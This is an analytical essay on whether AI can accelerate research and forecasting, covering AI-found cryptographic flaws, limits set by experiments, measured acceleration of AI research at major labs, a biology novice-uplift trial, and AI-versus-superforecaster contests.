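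An attacker might not have to try every possible key. Some widely used encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Nobody has proved that finding them has to be slow, and in 1994 Peter Shor found a fast method for quantum computers, although none yet built is powerful enough to use it against real keys. Confidence in everyday ciphers comes mainly from decades of failed attempts to break them. Those failures are weaker evidence of security now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

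Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that AI had found improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company's researchers, working independently with unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws are as old as the methods themselves, because they lie in the mathematics and not in any particular program. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier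 than they had intended.

Few people can tell how serious the weaknesses are, because the statement does not name the affected ciphers or describe the methods. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). But the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat. A weakness that makes a cipher a thousand times easier to break may still leave it impractical to break, but one that makes it a billion billion times easier could be a disaster.

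Defenders can also limit what attackers can do by switching to new ciphers, but these too rest on unproven assumptions. Switching also doesn't protect old messages, because anyone who has stored copies can wait for a method that breaks the old cipher.

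## Research that depends on experiments

A programmer can test an idea in seconds, but a biologist may have to wait a week for cells to grow, and a doctor may have to wait years to learn whether a drug saves lives. AI that thinks better or faster than people will speed up research with slow experiments only if it needs fewer observations or saves time on everything else. People disagree widely about how far better thinking can replace observation.

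### Physics from a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008) takes the most optimistic view. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and one night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After seven weeks the flickering stops. The 4.2 million bits form a picture, and physicists suspect that it shows objects in a universe with more dimensions than ours. They have ten years to think before each new picture arrives. The second and third help them refine their theory of how that universe works, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

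The people in the story stand for an AI, and the slow aliens who sent the message stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, holds about seven million bits, far more than the 30 yes-or-no answers needed to pick one theory out of a billion. But the bits have to be relevant to the question. At 30 frames a second, an apple falls about two centimetres between the first frame and the third. The distances predicted by Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by less than the width of an atom, while each pixel covers perhaps a millimetre, so the video can't show which theory is right.

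Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can learn about a quantity from data uncorrelated with it, so the careful version of his claim still holds. A superintelligence might think of general relativity because the mathematics is elegant, but it would need other observations, such as the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, to find out whether the theory was true.

The thinkers in the story also get a lot of help. They begin with centuries of mathematics and physics from their own universe. Later they gain access to the aliens' internet and read their physics papers. They learn far more from the experiments in those papers than the aliens had, but somebody still had to do the experiments. Learning more from existing results may be the most realistic part of the story, because old records contain facts that people have missed, such as signs of a patient's sex in photographs of the retina.

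### Filling the gaps between facts

The investor Clifford Sosin takes nearly the opposite view. In a 2026 essay that Noah Smith quotes, he writes that people know only a few facts about the world and use reasoning to fill the gaps. He thinks this works reliably enough in mathematics, coding and most administrative work for a better reasoner to do extremely well. But he thinks even the best reasoner produces no new facts, because those come only from contact with reality.

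The work of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier shows both how much reasoning can shorten a search and why observation is still necessary. In 1846 he calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Astronomers in Berlin pointed a telescope where he told them to and found Neptune that night, within one degree of the predicted place. His calculation had spared them a search of the whole sky. Le Verrier later tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in much the same way, by predicting a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. A better reasoner might have thought of relativity sooner, but astronomers still had to look at the sky to find out whether each predicted planet existed.

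Sosin also underestimates how much laboratory work reasoning can save. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. It has since predicted more than 200 million others, and measuring one of these can take months. AlphaFold only filled the space between known facts, as Sosin describes, but that space was very large.

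Even the most intelligent researcher needs a minimum number of experiments. An experiment with two possible results can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average. To find the right theory among a billion equally likely ones, an ideal experimenter therefore needs about 30 such experiments. Someone whose experiments each rule out only a quarter of the remaining possibilities needs about 72. Choosing better experiments can save more than half of those 72, but no amount of intelligence can reduce the number below about 30.

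Smith replies to the pessimists that language may not be the only subject with patterns too diffuse for people to explain. He calls such patterns "cloud laws" and suspects that AI could find them in economics, turbulence and the behaviour of plasmas. He also expects AI to learn from the unwritten knowledge of factory workers. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of small tricks spread among many employees. Smith imagines factories that record everything their workers do, so that AI can find patterns in the recordings, suggest small changes and learn from the results.

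Sosin could accept all of this, because Smith's factories still depend on measurements and experiments. But if Smith is right, people have drawn only a small fraction of the conclusions that existing data support.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a further obstacle in experiments on people, because societies will not let AI systems try out drugs or economic policies as fast as the systems can propose them. In reply, the AI Futures Project argues that AI may come to need far fewer trials. It notes that self-driving cars took two decades to develop, yet some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. ChatGPT also has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a more efficient learner might learn a lot about people from them without formal experiments.

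The teenagers show that a learner can pick up a skill quickly when other people already have it, but discovering something nobody knows can require new data. If a new drug harms one patient in 1,000 for reasons that no existing data reveal, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Better reasoning can't reduce that number without another source of information about the harm.

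### How waiting limits a speed-up

Waiting for experiments limits a research project in the same way that waiting for tests limits a programmer. If waiting takes up a fraction w of the time and AI makes the rest of the work S times as fast, the whole project goes

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ S)

times as fast.

| Share of time spent waiting | Gain if thinking is 10 times as fast | Gain if thinking is infinitely fast |
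|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| A tenth | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| A hundredth | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed. The gain can be tenfold if waiting takes up just a tenth of the time.

Waiting time can change, although the calculation treats it as fixed. If better judgement lets researchers skip two-thirds of the experiments, the maximum speedup for the project that was half waiting rises from 2 times to 6 times. Researchers can also run experiments side by side if they can pay for the equipment. But waiting can get longer as thinking speeds up, because researchers have more ideas to test on the same equipment.

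### AI that speeds up AI research

Experiments in AI research run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for anything to grow or heal. However, training a large model can take months, and researchers share a limited supply of chips. Speeding up AI research matters more for AI risk than speeding up any other field, because AI systems that improve AI research could help build more capable successors.

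The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times for this speedup, and says METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

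Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. As Mowshowitz notes, the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which would show how much experiments slow the work down.

The published estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggested that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests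 than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. The post uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

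labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

where labour includes work by AI. With the same computing power, doubling the labour makes progress 2^0.55, or about 1.5, times as fast. Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour.

Greenblatt's formula gives much larger gains than the waiting-time calculation, but only when AI helps a great deal. Suppose researchers spend 45 percent of their time waiting. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, the waiting-time calculation gives a gain of 1.4 times, close to the 1.5 from Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes everything else 1,000 times faster, the waiting-time calculation gives 2.2 times, while Greenblatt's formula gives 45 times for a thousandfold increase in labour. Whether AI research could speed up enormously without more chips depends on which is closer to the truth, and we can't tell that from a speed-up of about two.

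Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said it had, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low.

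#### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 AI agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

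A success rate like this can produce a fairly small gain in speed. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46 percent of the time and the person redoes the failures, the average task takes about 2.1 hours of the person's time (0.5 + 0.54 × 3), which is only 1.4 times as fast. In a September report on the same subject, OpenAI wrote that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from rising as fast as the company's measures of activity.

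Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen steadily, and the lab credited one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. However, on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

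These reports conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI counted completed tasks, while METR and Google tracked how fast models improve. A company can automate half of its short tasks without improving its models much faster, if the other half or the experiments still limit the pace. The companies may also differ in how much they use AI and how short of chips they are. The picture also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that its internal models make that reading hard to defend.

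Even where progress has accelerated, it may be getting more expensive. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each further unit of AI progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that good ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, AI has to keep making research more productive just to hold the pace steady.

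There is fairly good evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic, but only weak evidence about its size and cause. The companies could provide better evidence by publishing how long their experiments wait for chips and how the pace changes when AI use rises but computing power does not.

### Biology in a real laboratory

Laboratory work requires manual skill as well as good ideas. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI could help novices with this work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus, so the result matters for judging whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

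AI made no significant difference. Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. When growing cells, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

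So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, which could matter if a great many people tried.

The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it also can't show how much later models, which are much more capable, would help. Tests on a computer are quicker to repeat for each new model. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in interpreting raw data and handling everyday laboratory science. But mid-2025 models also did well on biology tests, and their scores were a poor guide to how much they helped in the laboratory.

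Experts have different problems from beginners. A trained biologist doesn't need to learn how to keep a dish of cells free of bacteria, but may gain a lot from advice on which experiment to run next. The trial didn't test that kind of help. AI could help experts a lot while leaving beginners stuck, or help beginners with routine steps that experts already find easy.

Even experts with perfect advice have to wait for experiments to finish. Many human cells grown in a dish take about a day to divide, and directly testing whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes five years. Researchers can save time by measuring an early sign of success instead, and better reasoning might find more reliable signs. But a treatment can improve the sign without improving the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often preceded sudden death, and that certain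 drugs suppressed them. They reasonably inferred that the drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients who took a placebo.

An AI system might have noticed warning signs in the existing data. But unless those data showed that the drugs were deadly, only a trial could have done so. In biology, AI can therefore probably do a lot to improve how researchers choose and interpret experiments, but less to shorten the time from a promising drug to proof that it works.

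### Choosing what to investigate

Research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking and which results matter. Epoch AI tested some of these skills in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) by giving six recent models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

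On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They did better at some practical work, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. These tasks come from a single organisation, so the exact scores may not apply elsewhere. But two models that tie on standard tests performed differently on these tasks, which is good evidence that the standard tests don't measure something important.

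*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap might exist because nobody could do much better at open-ended work, or because such work gives models too little to learn from.

A ceiling can't explain the models' results on Epoch's tasks so far, because employees do better. A lack of training signals is the more likely explanation. A proof checker can immediately identify which of a model's attempts worked, but there is no easy way to determine which of two research questions will prove more fruitful. Using another model as the judge may not help. Epoch found that models rated their own output above better human work, so training a model on such ratings could reinforce its faults.

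The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research already has enough good signals. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he suggests measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Cindy Wu, whose objection he discusses, replies that finding a measure a model can't game is most of the work. Better prediction is a useful signal, but GPT-2 predicted text better than people while writing much worse.

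None of this shows how far machines could surpass the best human researchers at choosing what to investigate, because nobody has calculated what an ideal researcher would achieve. A test could at least measure how much training helps. Researchers could collect thousands of past projects, hide the results, and train a model to predict which of several proposed experiments would be most useful. They could then compare the model with leading scientists on new proposals and run all the experiments, including those that nobody favoured. If the model kept improving as it saw more projects and overtook the scientists, missing signals would explain much of the present gap. If it stopped improving, the cause could be a limit on what anyone can know in advance or a poor training method.

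## Forecasting world events

Choosing an experiment means guessing how it will turn out. Many people make similar guesses about elections, wars and interest rates, and some publish them as probabilities that anyone can score afterwards. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor chose this kind of forecasting as an example of a task that people already do about as well as it can be done. (Their other example is persuading people to act against their own interests.)

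They accept that machines far outdo people at chess, but they attribute this to speed, which helps with few real-world tasks. They think chance is what limits forecasters, because it makes the irreducible error high. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially people who work in teams and use simple automated tools. They admit it is unclear how much to allow for small human faults such as poor *calibration*. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

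The AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting may have little room left to improve. But it doesn't accept today's best people as the limit, because the best known method keeps changing, and each one could have been mistaken for the limit in its time. Someone writing in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the best forecasters. In 2010 they would have named individual "superforecasters", people with outstanding records whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and in 2020 teams of superforecasters. (The dates are approximate, since the tournaments in which Tetlock found them began in 2011.) Around 2015, the forecasting site Metaculus also developed better ways to combine many people's forecasts.

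This is a good reason not to treat the current best as the limit, but it doesn't show that large improvements are still possible. The improvements may have been getting smaller, and the essay gives no scores that would show whether they were.

### Why large errors look small

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They average it over many questions, and lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. Someone who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages

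0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

No other forecast does better on average. Someone who says 80 percent averages

0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22

For any event with probability p and any forecast f, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of irreducible error and the square of the forecaster's own error. Squaring makes a moderate mistake look tiny. If the irreducible error is 0.21, being ten percentage points off raises the expected score only to 0.22, while someone who knows nothing and always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

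Luck can hide differences this small. In a set of 100 independent questions like this one, a forecaster who wrongly says 80 percent will beat one who rightly says 70 percent about one time in nine. The better forecaster's expected lead doesn't reach twice its typical random error until about 340 questions.

Yet the same ten points can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a ticket costs £20 and pays £100 if an event does not happen, which is a fair price if the event has an 80 percent chance of happening. A buyer who knows that the chance is 70 percent gets back £30 a ticket on average, a profit of 50 percent. So one forecaster may have much better judgement than another even when their Brier scores are nearly equal.

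### How the chance depends on what you know

The 70 percent in this example is the best estimate for someone with certain information, and someone who knows more can do better. Suppose an insider can sort such events into two equal groups, one with a 90 percent chance and one with a 50 percent chance. The insider's average score is

½ × 0.09 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.17

An outsider who says 70 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and makes the best use of what they know, but still scores 0.21. As in the coin game, more information lowers the irreducible error.

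Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. When an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, Narayanan and Kapoor think the number mostly reflects how unknowable the future is, so more observation is unlikely to help much.

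The AI Futures Project replies that somebody with complete foreknowledge would say 0 or 100 percent in both cases, and that knowing whether Xi Jinping plans to invade Taiwan soon could completely change a forecast of war. It also points out that forecasters disagree widely. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter at 40 percent or more. If they all have roughly the same public information, many of their forecasts must differ noticeably from the best estimate that information allows.

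Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody outside Xi's circle can find out what he plans. For a forecaster who reads only public sources, that uncertainty is as hard to remove as the luck of a coin toss. But an AI system can read many more public sources than a person. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, the company that built the system, says such a system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

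### Professionals against bots

Metaculus has run the most careful series of forecasting contests between people and AI. In the contest that *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes, ten professional forecasters chosen for their records answered 99 questions between January and April 2026. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered the same questions in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. The bot team consisted of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, or the average when the answer was a number.

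The contest uses a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. For each question, it is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both are the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 60 percent and the professionals 50, the bots gain 18 points. These are the averages per question:

| Period | Bots' average score | Statistically clear lead for the professionals? |
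|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82 percent as much probability as the professionals did. By the summer of 2026, they typically gave it 99.7 percent as much. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer 2026 gap 93.5 percent of the time.

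A tie in such a contest can hide a real difference in skill. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a team that says 80 percent loses to a team that says 70 percent by an average of only 2.8 points. The spring result had a margin of error of 3.6 points, and the summer result's margin was probably larger. So one team's forecasts could have been several percentage points closer to the best estimate on every question without producing a detectable difference in score.

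The professionals still did better as individuals. Nine of them beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Using a larger team of bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals. Top human forecasters also use AI to find information, according to de Neufville, so AI may account for part of the human score in such contests.

#### The Metaculus Cup

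People and bots also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. On 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. When it ended in September, AI systems took first and second place, the first win for an AI, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

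Winning takes luck as well as skill, and de Neufville compares these results to exhibition matches. Fifty questions are too few to separate forecasters of similar ability, and a company with a good system is more likely to be noticed if it wins than if it finishes fortieth. Metaculus also enters simpler bots of its own. In the spring, one of them came 33rd of 1,130, but *AI forecasting in 2026* adds that it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

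### A race against forecasts from 2024

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. Half its questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events. The other half ask how published statistics, such as share prices, will change. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above them for the first time on the questions from prediction platforms. Two months earlier, *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, had cited a projection by the institute of parity by mid-2027.

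Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026), pointing out that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and research has found that teams beat individuals. The institute lists the age of the human forecasts among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

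Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome, but it is right to object that a two-year-old score doesn't measure how well the best people would do now, with better tools. The Metaculus contests avoid most of these problems because their professionals answer the same new questions as the bots and can talk to each other. Those contests also ended in a tie.

Both contests are better evidence about some kinds of questions than others. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Conditional questions matter more for decisions than the usual ones, because someone choosing a policy needs to know what each option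 would lead to.

### Can anyone beat the market?

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price reflects the traders' collective estimate of its probability. ForecastBench shows its forecasters this price, or the equivalent estimate from the platform that supplied the question, which raises the question of whether their forecasts add any information.

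In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum writer Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 did significantly worse. After a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. This correction is needed because, among hundreds of forecasters, a few will beat the market by luck.

The two strongest results came from Cassi's system and the superforecasters. On 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with the market's 0.100. Each result would be significant if tested on its own. Dominus argues that testing them this way is fair because other people had singled out these two before he ran the analysis. The evidence that they beat the market is suggestive but fairly weak.

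The test is also a little harsh, because it compares the forecasts with a price ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw. But even the older price was hard to improve on. On a scale where always saying 50 percent scores 50, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

If people and machines both start from the market price and adjust it slightly, they will get similar scores whatever their abilities. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A tie on these questions may partly reflect a shared starting point. Testing both groups on questions without a market would remove this problem.

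Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a more recent win for people. On the day before the election, the company's forecasts for 16 races had an average Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket, if the Democrat won an uncalled race in Alaska, or 0.108 compared with 0.130 if the Republican won it. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52 percent chance and the market gave him 43 percent, and he won. They also gave Democrats better odds than the market did in Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won there too. A single correct hunch that Democrats would do well across the country could explain much of the lead, so the 16 races amount to far fewer than 16 independent tests.

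AI forecasting companies also make claims about their own systems. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander grants that readers may be sceptical of these claims, but reports that even a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots. A company's statement that its system makes money by trading would not prove that the system forecasts well. The company could advertise only its good months, and a fast program can profit by reacting to news a few seconds before other traders, without any special ability to predict events. A complete record of trades, checked by an outsider, would be much better evidence.

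A market's accuracy also does not prove that it is near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some important areas. Forecasters can correct a systematic bias, so that part of the error is reducible. A better-informed forecaster could also beat the well-calibrated forecasts, as the insider beat the outsider who always said 70 percent.

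### Weather, where the limit comes from physics

Scientists know more about the limits of forecasting the weather than about the limits of forecasting world events, because they can simulate the atmosphere and see how quickly small errors grow. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that better measurements could extend forecasts only up to a limit. A small error in measuring a gust soon spoils the forecast for a thundercloud, then for a storm, and finally for a whole continent. Small disturbances spread faster than large ones, so each improvement in detail extends the forecast by less than the last.

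A simple version of the calculation shows why this creates a limit. In one standard theory of turbulence, errors at half the size take about 0.63 times as long to double in size. Suppose errors at the largest scale take five days to do so. Starting from errors half as large adds 3.2 days, halving them again adds 2.0, and so on. Even with infinitely fine measurements, the total is only

5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

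The five days are only an illustration, but detailed simulations give a similar result. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. Useful forecasts at the time reached about ten days ahead. Reducing the errors in the starting measurements by 90% would extend that by up to five days.

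Weather forecasts have improved by about one day per decade since the 1980s, meaning that a six-day forecast is about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years earlier. Machine learning has improved them further. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared their program GenCast with the leading conventional system on forecasts up to 15 days ahead. GenCast was more accurate on 97 percent of 1,320 measures, which shows that forecasters had not reached the limit of accuracy, even with excellent data and daily feedback.

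#### A test of the two-week limit

The limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted may be less firm than it seemed. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind program, until its forecasts came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This cut the error in ten-day forecasts by 86 percent, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

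Nobody could have made those forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also made up for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different program, its errors fell by at most 21 percent.

Another reason for doubt is a 2023 finding by Tobias Selz and George Craig that a similar program, Pangu-Weather, did not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. In the real atmosphere, a tiny disturbance can grow into a different storm. A program that smooths such disturbances away makes the weather look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim give a reason to re-examine the two-week limit, but they have not shown that anyone can forecast beyond it.

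### Life outcomes, where better methods hardly helped

Nobody has equations for a person's life like the ones weather forecasters have for how air moves. In the Fragile Families Challenge, sociologists measured how well researchers could predict life outcomes without them. Matthew Salganik and colleagues describe the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

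The organisers had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth, and had nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each from before the child turned ten. They gave 160 teams this information, along with what had happened to half the families by the time the child was 15. The teams had to predict six outcomes for the others, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

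The organisers scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

so a perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. If one family in ten were evicted, always saying 10 percent would give a Brier score of 0.09. An R² of 0.05 would improve it only to about 0.086.

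The teams used many methods, including complex machine learning, yet the best entries were only slightly better than a simple formula that used four pieces of information. The size of the error depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on which method it used. When people try so many different methods and reach nearly the same accuracy, the data probably limit them more than their skill does.

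Lives may be more predictable than this result suggests. The teams could learn from only about 2,100 families, too few to reveal complicated patterns, and the data stopped six years before the outcomes. A forecaster with data on millions of families, or with information about the year before an eviction, might do much better. Later interviews with 40 of the families suggested that large errors will remain in many such tasks even with big datasets, because surveys miss much of what shapes a life and some decisive events happen after the forecast is made.

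Geopolitical forecasting has had no comparable test. Bots and professionals have converged on similar scores, as the 160 teams did, but their methods are less independent of each other. The bots learned from human writing, use the same news and can often look up the same market prices, so they could make the same mistakes as people and have the same limits.

### What a tie can mean

In the 2026 contests, the best AI systems forecast ordinary short-term questions about as well as the best people. This tie could mean that both have reached the same ceiling, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies, or that machines are on their way past the human level and the contests happened to take place as they drew level. On the Metaculus scale, the bots went from 20 points behind to almost level in about a year. Chess programs were also evenly matched with world champions for a short time before far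 surpassing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, and so far it hasn't. *AI is not normal technology* goes too far in calling this prediction already partly falsified, because Narayanan and Kapoor did not predict that AI would remain behind.

Some evidence suggests that present systems can still improve. According to de Neufville, they still can't read some web pages that people can, and are sometimes too confident. In the spring contest, Metaculus ran standard and longer-reasoning versions of eight models, and the longer-reasoning version did better for all eight. If bots with these faults can match the professionals, the professionals probably have some room to improve too, though it may be small.

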